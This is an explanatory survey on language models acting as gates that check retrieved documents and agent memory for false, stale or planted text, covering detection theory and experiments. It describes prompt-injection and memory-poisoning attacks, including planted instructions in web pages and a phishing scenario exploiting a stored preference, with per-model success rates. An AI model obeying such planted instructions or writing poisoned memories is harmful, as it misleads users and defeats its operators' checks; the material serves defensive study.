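# Using language models to check other models' retrieved documents and memory for corruption

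## How one model can check what another model reads

A language model can act as a judge of the text another model reads, deciding whether a document, passage or stored note is corrupted or safe to use. AI assistants need such a check because they work largely from text that nobody has vetted, such as web pages, shared files, emails and notes they wrote in earlier sessions. Some of this text is corrupted context, meaning that it is false, stale, contradictory, misleading or planted, and can cause the model that reads it to make mistakes. A gate is a check that keeps or drops an item before the main model reads it. A panel is a group of judges whose verdicts are combined into one decision, for instance by majority vote.

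### Retrieval and memory

A language model learns from a fixed body of training text, so it doesn't know yesterday's news or what is in a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a search step. The operator first cuts a collection of documents into passages and stores them in an index. When a user asks a question, a search program ranks the passages by how well they match it and copies the best few into the prompt, the text the model receives. The model then writes its answer from the question and the passages. In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, for example, Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) used 512-word passages and gave the model the top five. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) lists among RAG's practical advantages that the answer can point to the document behind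 it and that the operator can update the index without retraining the model.

Agent memory works in a similar way, except that the agent is also the author. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a file system, and its memory is text that it stores in one session and reads again in later ones. According to Microsoft (2026), assistants' memories hold personal preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and standing instructions such as a request for formal replies. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the cycle with two formulas. If M is the store and U is what the user supplies in a session (a question plus any attached document), the writing step W produces an enlarged store:

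M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session the model G answers a new input U′ with the help of whatever the retrieval step R selects:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

In some products, the model saves memories itself by calling a memory tool. In others, a separate program called the memory manager processes the conversation and selects what to keep. Some assistants load every memory into the prompt, while others load only the memories closest in meaning to the question. Because the attached document is part of the input from which memories are saved, a stranger's text can end up in the memory store even though the stranger never had access to it.

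### Why models trust what comes back

David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares language models with databases. A well-built database treats a user's entry as data, whatever it contains. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates instructions from material to read. It may therefore follow a sentence in a retrieved page that is worded as an instruction.

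Stored notes pose a further difficulty because they don't show how their claims were reached. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, describes an agent that concludes, halfway through a thread, that a customer is on the enterprise plan. Nobody checks this, and when the note is retrieved four days later, its record number and timestamp make it look like the result of a lookup.

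Bronder tested the effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by asking for the colour code of a named item, putting a wrong code in the conversation and allowing the model to abstain. The model adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when it appeared in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier remark by the assistant. A repeat four days later gave 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. A wrapper that marked the record as unchecked did not help, and the model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the user announced the records in advance, the model also adopted the wrong code from ordinary text, in 60 of 60 trials, compared with 57 of 60 from a tool result. In a separate run, the model had a reliable checking tool, used it every time and adopted no false code in 96 trials. The 60 out of 60 is hard to attribute to chance, but these results come from one model on one artificial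 task.

Bronder's model had no knowledge about the colour codes, which probably matters a good deal. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt stating that the capital of France is London. Work from 2021 found that models often kept to the memorised fact. *IRB* (2026), a benchmark of factual accuracy, found much the same in recent leading models. When the search step fetched the wrong documents, models that knew the answer tended to keep to it, and others often declined to answer. Models therefore trust a text most when they have nothing to compare it with, as with a customer's contract, last week's change of policy or a user's habits. Agent memory consists mostly of such things. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, from OWASP, an organisation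 that catalogues software vulnerabilities, counts memory files as part of an agent's trusted operating environment, where a corrupted entry can continue to pass for legitimate guidance.

### Kinds of corrupted context

The simplest kind of corruption is an honest mistake, such as the note about the enterprise plan. Summarising can also introduce mistakes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which stored notes sometimes made a user's claim sound more certain than the user had. Ordinary web pages can't be assumed correct either. For *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and had a model compare every page with the known answer. The model rated about 52% of the pages correct, although some of the rest may not have addressed the question.

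A stale fact was true when someone wrote it down. Lin and colleagues point out that a former policy can be relevant to a historical audit but unfit to guide a current task, so whether the text counts as corrupted depends on the question. A contradiction involves at least two texts, so two entries may each pass inspection alone and cause a problem only when both appear in the same prompt.

Machine-written filler can crowd out independent sources without containing anything false. Yu and colleagues added generated articles to their pages until two thirds of the pool was synthetic. More than 80% of the top ten results were then synthetic, but answer accuracy stayed between 68% and 70%, so accuracy alone did not reveal that the system had lost most of its independent sources. Ghadamyari and Habibi used generated clickbait instead of polished rewrites, and accuracy fell from 84% to 28% at the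 same level of contamination. In the simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), answers collapsed when models retrieved articles they had written themselves.

Planted text, also called poisoned text, is corrupted context that somebody added on purpose. It may be a false fact or an instruction to the model, such as a line in a CV telling a screening system to approve the applicant. It can also look like any other kind of corrupted context. A false preference planted in an assistant's memory may read just like a true one, and a judge has only the text and its surroundings as evidence.

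### Four points at which a judge can stand

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives "always prioritise urgent-looking emails" as an example of a memory that is harmless by itself. Many busy people would want that, but it becomes dangerous when a phishing email arrives, which poses as a message from a trusted sender and presses the reader to act at once. Suppose the sentence starts out in a guide to office productivity, which someone adds to a company's document collection.

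A judge can first check the guide when the system indexes it. At this point the judge sees one document or a whole batch, and can compare new documents with the rest of the collection, which helps it catch duplicates and floods of similar pages. It can take longer because no user is waiting, and it reads each document only once, however often people later retrieve it. But it doesn't have the user's question or the email. The productivity guide is ordinary advice and should pass.

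Filler, such as clickbait, is a strong reason to check documents early. Ghadamyari and Habibi tested a pool that was two-thirds clickbait. Removing bad pages after choosing the top ten left the model with an average of 0.8 documents per question and 23% accuracy. Screening all the candidates before choosing the top ten kept accuracy at 83%. Yu and colleagues also recommend checking documents before indexing them.

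Next, an employee asks the assistant to summarise the guide, and the assistant proposes to store the sentence as one of the employee's preferences. A judge of memory writes receives the proposed note, the conversation that produced it and the memories already in the store. The most useful thing for it to check is whether the note came from the user's request or from a document. Here it came from a document, so the judge has good grounds to refuse. If the employee had typed the same sentence as a request, the judge would have had to let it through, and the danger would have been the same. The check must also run at the right point. Pulipaka and colleagues note that when a separate memory manager does the writing, it runs after the assistant has taken in the document, so a defence that acts during the conversation comes too early to catch the write.

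Weeks later, an email says the employee's account will close today unless they confirm their password, and the assistant retrieves its note. A judge at retrieval can now see the harmful combination for the first time, but only if the designer shows it the note, the task, the email and the other memories retrieved with the note. Without the email, it can assess the note no better than a judge could when the note was written. A judge at retrieval also has to check every item each time, while the user waits. Ghadamyari and Habibi's gate, for instance, reads each retrieved page separately and answers whether it instructs an AI, whether it is filler or misleading, and whether it is relevant to the query.

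If every check fails, the assistant puts the fraudulent email at the top of the list and the employee follows the link. A judge called in afterwards has the most evidence: the bad outcome, the log of what the assistant read and did, and the note's provenance, a record of who or what wrote it, when, and from which sources. It has to find the text responsible and help undo the damage. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a planted memory may act weeks after it entered, with no visible anomaly at either moment, so an investigation fails unless the system kept that record. Deleting the note may not be enough, because the assistant could have derived other notes from it, such as a note that this user likes urgent invoices paid the same day. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that learn skills from their own past work,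 in which removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all.

### Measures

Most judges give each text a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the judge flags it. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested several models, among them Tev1-4B, a small model built for quick decisions, on 150 attack texts and 150 harmless ones. With the threshold at its default of 0.5, the rates for Tev1-4B correspond to these counts:

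| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack texts | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Harmless texts | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Recall is the share of corrupted items that a check flags, here 110 of 150, or 73%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags by mistake, here 0 of 150, though with so few texts the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. Both figures depend on the threshold, the score an item must reach to be flagged. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that a check scores a random corrupted item above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tev1-4B's AUROC was 0.997, which means it scored nearly every attack above the harmless texts, but it missed 40 attacks because their scores fell below the threshold of 0.5. With a threshold tuned to allow 1% false alarms, its recall rose to 96%.

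A detector with a high AUROC can thus still make poor, sometimes useless, decisions. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, changed the planted passages in a test of their own detector. It kept an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the changed passages at the threshold in use. At a threshold allowing 5% false alarms, it would have missed 32%. They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned documents and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold in use. Recall is hard to interpret without that rate, because a check that flags everything has perfect recall.

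The share of flags that are false also depends on the base rate, the share of checked items that are corrupted. Half the texts in the Tev1-4B test were attacks. But if only 10 of the 10,000 notes in a store are corrupted, a checker with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 100 good notes and at most 10 bad ones.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which planted text makes the main model do what the attacker wants, so it measures the whole system rather than the judge. In Ghadamyari and Habibi's test without a gate, the attack worked on 275 (27.9%) of the 986 questions for which the search step had fetched the planted page. Studies often differ in whether they also count questions for which the page was never fetched, and with memory there are more stages at which an attempt can fail.

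### How often planted memories take hold

Companies are already trying to plant favourable memories of themselves in AI assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct attempts in web links in email traffic, made by 31 real companies. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, so the count does not show how many attempts worked.

In May 2026, Pulipaka and colleagues reported how often they succeeded in planting false memories in six models then current. They used 700 test cases, each pairing a document with a false memory for the assistant to store. Of these memories, 500 concerned how the assistant talks (preferences, beliefs, manner) and 200 concerned what it does with its tools. In separate later sessions without the document, the team tested whether a stored memory came back and whether the assistant acted on it. The retrieval and use figures below are for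 later questions related to the memory's subject, and the use figures count only cases in which the memory came back.

| Model | Written, % (talk / actions) | Retrieved, % (talk / actions) | Used once retrieved, % (talk / actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 / 97.0 | 94 / 98 | 42 / 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 / 91.5 | 92 / 96 | 54 / 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 / 6.5 | 91 / 94 | 69 / 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 / 67.0 | 90 / 95 | 83 / 89 |
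| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 / 81.0 | 91 / 95 | 78 / 82 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 / 88.5 | 95 / 95 | 85 / 80 |

The writing rates are for the team's optimised attack on models that manage their own memory. An older, simpler attack stayed below 5% on both GPT models and at zero on Claude, but planted 62 to 79% of the talk memories in the other three models. Using a separate memory manager lowered the rates for every model, though the optimised attack still planted 75% of the talk memories with GPT-5.5 and 13.6% with Claude. The team also tried a model that scanned incoming documents, and repeated some of the attacks on live products.

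With all three stages combined and a memory manager choosing what to retrieve, the attack succeeded in 41 to 74% of related conversations for talk and 3 to 66% for actions. The wide range for actions probably comes mostly from the writing stage, where Claude refused nearly everything and the other models refused little. On unrelated questions, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time for talk and 5% for actions. A planted memory therefore has almost no visible effect until its subject comes up.

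## What theory says a judge can and cannot detect

Some limits apply to any model used as a judge. They follow from how rare corruption is, how closely corrupted text resembles clean text, how often several judges make the same mistake, and which clean examples the operator used to set the threshold. Each limit has a short derivation from an assumption that can fail in practice.

### Base rates

Suppose a collection holds a million passages, of which 100 are corrupted, and a judge has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. The judge flags 90 of the corrupted passages. It also flags 2% of the 999,900 clean ones, or about 20,000. Someone who reviews the flags will read about 223 passages for every corrupted one they find. With π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

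πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

which comes to 0.45% here. Perfect recall would raise it only to 0.50%, because it adds ten correct flags to a pile of 20,000. Halving F would nearly double it. For half of the flags to be correct, F would have to fall to 0.009%, about one clean passage in 11,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day and two intrusions, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them.

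Language models that check citations face the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of such models, puts the base rate of bad citations at roughly 1 to 5%. If 2% of citations were bad, about 24 of every 25 flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would be false.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the flagged items. If a gate drops them, the million-passage collection loses 2% of its good passages, and 10 corrupted ones remain among about 980,000, a tenth of the original density. That loss may be acceptable where many passages repeat the same facts. It is less acceptable in an agent's memory, where a dropped note may have been the only record of a user's allergy.

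The calculation assumes that the judge's rates are the same in use as in testing and that somebody knows the base rate. The base rate is usually a guess, since anyone who knew which passages were corrupted would have removed them. It also differs between the collection and the passages retrieved for a prompt. Attackers write passages to match particular questions, so planted passages that make up one in 10,000 of the collection may make up several of the top ten results for a targeted question. If five of the ten are planted, the same judge will on average flag 4.5 of them and 0.1 of the clean ones, so nearly all of its flags will be correct.

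Most questions are not targets, however, and for them the cost of a gate is the clean text it drops. If the system retrieves ten clean passages and the judge errs on each independently with a probability of 2%, the chance that it drops at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

The chance of a false alarm grows with the amount of material checked. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that cuts a document into overlapping windows and flags the document if it flags any window. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would give a rate of 98% per document. To keep the overall rate at α across N parts, the rate per part has to be 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N). For example, keeping false alarms to 1% of questions, with ten passages per question, requires a rate of about 0.1% per passage.

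The weak point of this formula is its assumption that false alarms are independent. The share of questions that lose a passage could range from 2%, if the false alarms all fell on the same questions, to 20%, if they never coincided. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured the effect on AI agents by replaying the correct steps of benchmark tasks, so that every tool output was known to be harmless. In one benchmark, a small detector called ProtectAI v1 flagged 3.5% of outputs, which would have stopped 12.4% of tasks, close to the 12% that independence predicts with about 3.5 outputs per task. In the other, it flagged 5.1% of outputs but would have stopped only 6.8% of tasks, where independence predicts about 11%. A judge built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 came closer to independence in that second benchmark, flagging 4.4% of outputs, which would have stopped 9.0%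 of tasks.

### The limit of reading the text alone

A judge that receives only the text of an item cannot distinguish a corrupted item from a clean one with identical text. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the sources of corrupted and clean text differ. It is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the probability that a corrupted item falls in the set and the probability that a clean item does. TV is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they have no text in common.

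The limit follows in one step. The texts that a judge flags form a set. Its recall is the probability that a corrupted item falls in that set, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that a clean item does. Their difference cannot exceed the largest difference over all sets, so

recall − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

A judge that gives different verdicts on the same text is equivalent to a random choice among consistent judges, so it cannot do better than the best of them. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) uses this inequality to analyze detectors of AI-written essays.

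For a small example, suppose that an agent's notes come in only three kinds:

| Kind of note | Share of clean notes | Share of corrupted notes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact or preference | 90% | 60% |
| Recommends a company | 9% | 25% |
| Contains a command | 1% | 15% |

The best set to flag is recommendations and commands, which make up 40% of corrupted notes and 10% of clean ones. The total variation distance between corrupted and clean notes is therefore 0.30. An operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms has to flag commands alone and will catch 15% of the corrupted notes. A better judge cannot improve on these rates if it sees only the kind of note.

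*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derived a limit on AUROC from the same distance. At a false-alarm rate of F, recall is at most F + TV, and it can never exceed 1. AUROC is the average recall over all values of F from 0 to 1, and averaging the ceiling gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

An AUROC of 0.9 therefore requires a TV of at least 0.55.

These formulas matter only if corrupted and clean text overlap, and how much they overlap has to be measured. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, stated the inequality for checks that screen batches of documents as they enter a store, then measured how well such a check could do. They trained a classifier on thousands of batches, using only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each document's meaning. It separated planted batches perfectly from ordinary uploads, but it did no better than chance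 at separating them from legitimate uploads on equally obscure subjects, where it caught 4.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This doesn't settle how a language model would do with the same documents, because the classifier was not given their text and so could not have detected a false claim.

A language model can notice a false passage if it knows the relevant fact. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes well-written planted passages whose only defect is that they are false, and its test of how predictable the wording was ranked them less accurately than random guessing would. A judge that knows the capital of France will still reject a passage that says it is London. In terms of the inequality, the judge's knowledge makes that sentence improbable as clean text.

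A judge has no general knowledge to check a private fact against. Suppose half of a company's customers are on the enterprise plan and half are on the basic plan, and a corrupted note names the wrong plan. Half of the clean notes then say "enterprise", and so do half of the corrupted ones. For a judge that doesn't know which plan each customer is on, the total variation distance (TV) between clean and corrupted notes is 0, so its recall will equal its false-alarm rate whatever it does.

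Summaries make such cases common. A planted document may contain a suspicious instruction or an odd turn of phrase, but a faithful summary can omit these and keep the claim, leaving a later reader no sign of corruption. If the program that writes the summary sees only the document, summarising can never increase TV. Suppose a judge did better on summaries than any judge could on the originals. Someone could then summarise each original and use that judge's verdict on the summary, but this procedure would itself be a judge of originals, which is a contradiction. The agent's signature on the note won't reveal the corruption either, because the agent did write the note, as Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *Memlineage*.

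### What extra information changes

If the judge receives extra information with the text, the inequality applies to the text and that information together. The new TV can't be smaller, because the judge can ignore the extra information, and it may be much larger. In the example above, putting the billing record beside each note raises TV from 0 to 1, because every clean note matches its record and no corrupted note does.

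The user's question can have the same effect for stale text, such as a former policy that suits an audit but not a current task. The pattern across many questions is also informative. Pathak and Sharma built a second detector that used how recently documents had arrived and how many different questions retrieved them. It caught all the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, though they expect it to do worse when the attacker targets a popular subject.

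Comparing an entry with others helps a judge detect corruption as long as enough of the others are clean. *Prevented is Not Protected*, an October 2026 study of attacks on RAG, tested detectors that look for contrast among the passages retrieved for a question. Two of the detectors had an AUROC of 0.999 when one passage was planted and 0.46 when five were. Once planted passages agree with one another, the clean passage stands out instead. These results are for particular detectors, so a better comparison might still find signs of corruption.

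Several texts from the same source can also be easier to classify than one. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) showed that any difference between two sources, however small, becomes detectable with enough independent samples. The number needed can be large, and an attacker who needs only one note to succeed won't supply that many. For example, by a standard bound, 600 independent texts are enough to raise a total variation distance of 0.1 to at least 0.95.

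Provenance, the record of where each note came from, can help separate planted notes from clean ones even when their wording is identical. Suppose all planted notes and 5% of clean notes derive from outside documents. Flagging every note derived from an outside document then gives 100% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. This requires a record that the attacker can't alter and that is preserved each time the notes are summarized. This method won't catch the agent's own mistakes, because they have the same origin as its good notes.

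### Combining several judges

A panel can flag an item if any judge does, if most do, or only if all do. If three judges each have 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and they err independently, a majority vote has an 89.6% chance of catching a corrupted item. This is the sum of the chance that all three flag it (0.8³ = 51.2%) and the chance that exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%). The last column below uses the earlier example of a million passages with 100 corrupted.

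| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct / false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 5% | 80 / 50,000 |
| Any of three | 99.2% | 14.3% | 99 / 143,000 |
| Majority | 89.6% | 0.7% | 90 / 7,200 |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% | 51 / 125 |

The majority rule improves both rates at once, which changing a single judge's threshold cannot do. The other two rules improve one rate but worsen the other. Unanimity would suit a reviewer who has little time and can accept missing half of the corruption, because more than a quarter of the flagged passages would be corrupted.

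The gain from majority voting is an instance of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a larger majority vote is more often right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply this to repeated calls to a language model. If each of K independent judges errs with probability q < ½, the majority errs with probability at most

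e^(−2K(½ − q)²)

This upper bound is loose. For 17 judges that are each wrong a quarter of the time, it gives 12%, while the exact figure is about 1.2%. The experiments matched the theory, but they used an artificial judge that flipped correct labels at random, which guarantees independent errors.

The theorem also implies that adding judges makes a majority vote better at catching corruption that each judge usually catches, but worse at catching corruption that each judge usually misses. If a cleverly worded passage gets past each judge 60% of the time, one judge catches it in 40% of cases, a majority of three in 35% and a majority of nine in 27%.

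Independence is hard to obtain by calling one model repeatedly. A recall of 80% might mean that the model has an 80% chance of catching each corrupted text on each call, in which case voting over repeated calls works as Condorcet described. It might instead mean that the model always catches the same 80% of the texts and always misses the rest, in which case a thousand calls would still give 80%. Opening a fresh conversation for each call, as Rautenberg and Schippkus propose, prevents one call from influencing another, but it doesn't help the model catch the texts it consistently misses.

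The same goes for different models that share blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the loss with a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. Score a judge's error on an item as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. Let v be the variance of this score and r the correlation between the scores of any two judges. The average score of k judges then has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k, while the average of m independent judges has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of effective votes:

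m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation r | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic, since Kohli found an average of 0.39 among nine models on one task. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated, but r can also stand for the average over pairs. For a gate, it makes sense to calculate r separately for corrupted and clean items, because judges may miss the same corrupted items without raising false alarms on the same clean ones.

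Effective votes measure the variance of an average, so they don't translate directly into recall or false alarms. In a simple model, the three judges all give the same verdict on 40% of items, as if they were one judge, and err independently on the rest. Each still has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the correlation is 0.4. Compared with fully independent judges, majority recall falls from 89.6% to 85.8%, and false alarms rise from 0.7% to 2.4%. Correlated errors do the most damage when an operator relies on agreement as proof. Under the unanimity rule, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.01% to 2%, and the 125 false flags in the million-passage collection become 20,000.

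### Setting a threshold from clean examples

An operator often has plenty of clean text but few examples of corruption, and none of attacks that nobody has tried yet. Split conformal prediction sets a threshold from the clean text alone. The operator finalizes the judge, including its prompt, and then has it score a separate set of clean items, called the calibration set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) presents the method as a way to detect outliers with a guaranteed limit on false positives.

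The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose that the calibration set has 999 items and a new clean item arrives. If nothing distinguishes the new item from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The chance that it lands in the top ten is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. A judge that flags an item only when its score would be in the top ten therefore has a false-alarm rate of 1%. In general, for n calibration items, the operator calculates

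p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and flags the item if p ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. Ties count against flagging, so they can only lower the rate.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that any ordering of the 1,000 clean items was equally likely, but no knowledge of how the judge works or how its scores are distributed. It also requires enough calibration items. With 50, the smallest possible p is 1/51, or about 2%, so at α = 1% the judge would never flag anything.

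Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the false-alarm rate for a particular set can exceed α. With 99 items and α = 1%, the judge flags whatever scores above all 99, and there is a 13.5% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 2%. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, saw this spread when they applied the method to phishing and spam filters. With 100 calibration emails, the false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which fell to 0.2 points with 1,000 emails.

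The argument doesn't involve corrupted items, so it gives no guarantee about recall. A judge that assigned scores at random would meet the 1% limit and catch 1% of the corruption. Language models that state a probability have a milder form of this problem, because they tend to use a few round numbers. In tests by Bista and colleagues, GPT-4o gave only ten different scores across all the emails. No threshold produced a false-alarm rate just under 1%, so the method used one that gave 0.1% false alarms and 56% recall. Averaging three runs at a setting that varies the answers produced 105 different scores and raised recall to 73%, with 0.5% false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4 lost less recall, dropping from 93.8% to 87.5% as false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8%.

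The method can also handle the ten-passage problem if the operator calibrates on the highest score among the passages retrieved for each clean question, rather than on single passages. The limit then applies to questions, whether or not the errors on their passages are independent. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) does this for agent memory.

Corrupted items in the calibration set usually make the judge too cautious about flagging new ones, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains. If ten of the 999 supposedly clean notes are planted and have the ten highest scores, a new note has to outscore at least one of them before the judge flags it. The judge then raises almost no false alarms, but it may also miss nearly all corrupted notes. This is a concern for memory stores because nobody has vetted their contents.

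The false-alarm rate can exceed the guaranteed limit when future clean text differs from the calibration set. If an operator calibrates on tidy encyclopedia articles and the system then retrieves forum posts, a clean post may have an unusual score because it is a forum post. Its rank among the calibration scores is then no longer equally likely to take any value. The inequality for text-only judges also applies to old and new clean text. If the total variation distance between them is ε, the false-alarm rate can rise to at most α + ε. For a target of 1% and an ε of 0.05, that limit is 6%, but operators seldom know ε. Bista and colleagues calibrated a small fine-tuned model on legitimate emails from one archive and tested it on those from another. The false-alarm rate was 2.1%, against a target of 1%.

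The gaps are larger when thresholds set on curated examples are applied to real users' prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around its safety rules. They set the thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector's false alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it monitored. When they reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, the rate fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but recall also fell, from 93% to 74% for the Llama 3 model.

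## Experiments on retrieved documents

Ghadamyari and Habibi built two collections of documents for their November 2026 tests of decision models. They knew which documents were corrupted, so they could measure how well a gate separated those from the clean ones. A decision model is a language model that takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a score for each answer instead of writing a reply. Most of their results concern Kev-4B, an openly released decision model with four billion parameters, which they used without further training.

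### A small gate and a large judge

The collection for planted instructions has 1,000 questions from public Reddit threads, and the relevant page for each question is the thread it came from. For each of these pages, Ghadamyari and Habibi made a copy containing an instruction to the AI, for example to insert a marker word, promote a product or switch language. These instructions are harmless, and a program can check whether the answering model followed them. Some were visible on the page and others were only in its code. The collection also has 4,000 unrelated pages, 1,000 pages that copy a question's wording to outrank the real answer, and 300 harmless pages with instructions for human readers. The last group tests for false alarms, because a gate that reacts to any command will drop those pages too.

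The collection for filler has 200 search questions. Each comes with ten original passages and 20 clickbait articles that a language model wrote.

Of the three questions that the gate answers about each passage, only two affected the decision: whether it instructs an AI (score s₁) and whether it is filler or misleading (score s₂). The main rule for planted instructions was:

- If s₁ > 0.5 or s₂ > 0.95, drop the passage.
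- If s₁ is between 0.35 and 0.5, keep the passage, but write the whole answer under a prompt that asks for a citation in every sentence.
- Otherwise, keep the passage.

Nobody checked the citations, and a passage that received no score went through.

With no defence, 27.9% of attacks succeeded. Three known mitigations (removing hidden parts of the page, normalising unusual characters and asking for citations) reduced this to 13.6%. They stopped nearly all the hidden instructions but few of the visible ones. Adding the Kev gate lowered the rate to 5.7%. It stopped 86 attacks that had got past the mitigations, but eight others that had previously failed now succeeded. With the gate alone, 16.8% of attacks succeeded, so it worked best combined with the mitigations.

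Normalisation, one of the mitigations, also helped some attacks. In one group of pages, invisible characters garbled the instruction, and the answering model obeyed it on only 1 of 109 pages. After normalisation removed those characters, it obeyed on 35. Without a defence, the larger Llama-3.3-70B obeyed on 57.4% of the questions, about twice the rate of the 8-billion-parameter model used for the main results.

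Ghadamyari and Habibi then asked large language models acting as judges the same three questions. The last two rows below are for each gate used with the mitigations.

| | Kev-4B | Llama-3.3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for planted instructions | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Cost per 1,000 passages | $0.015 | $0.148 |
| Delay per passage | 76 ms | 1,147 ms |
| False alarms on harmless instructions | 2.2% | 18.3% |
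| Remaining attack success | 5.7% | 0.4% |

Another large judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.998 at almost the same price and took 647 ms per passage. Checking five passages one after another would add about 0.4 seconds to an answer with Kev and almost six seconds with the 70B judge. The full price gap holds only if Kev's graphics card, rented at $0.72 an hour, is never idle. If the card were busy only a tenth of the time, Kev would cost about as much as the judges.

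Kev wrongly flagged 4 of the 186 harmless pages, and the judge wrongly flagged 34 of the same pages. The pages came from eight templates, with about 23 pages per template, so the judge's 34 errors could come from misreading only two templates. On ordinary questions, the judge dropped 22% of the retrieved passages, but 98% of the dropped passages were built to outrank the real answer, so it wrongly dropped only about 0.4% of all retrieved passages. Neither gate reduced the share of ordinary questions that received a relevant answer, which was 85.6% with the mitigations alone, 86.2% with Kev and 86.6% with the judge.

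### Why all-or-nothing scores are hard to tune

An operator can adjust Kev by moving its threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.35 reduces attack success from 5.7% to 2.9% but raises false alarms from 2.2% to 27.4%. Raising it to 0.7 increases attack success to 10.1%. The large judges give nearly the same verdicts at a threshold of 0.2 as at 0.8, because 95 to 99% of their scores were exactly 0 or 1.

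A high AUROC does not rule this out. Suppose every score is 0 or 1, with recall R and false-alarm rate F. A random attack then scores above a random clean passage with probability R(1 − F), and the two tie with probability RF + (1 − R)(1 − F). A tie counts as half, so

AUROC = ½(1 + R − F)

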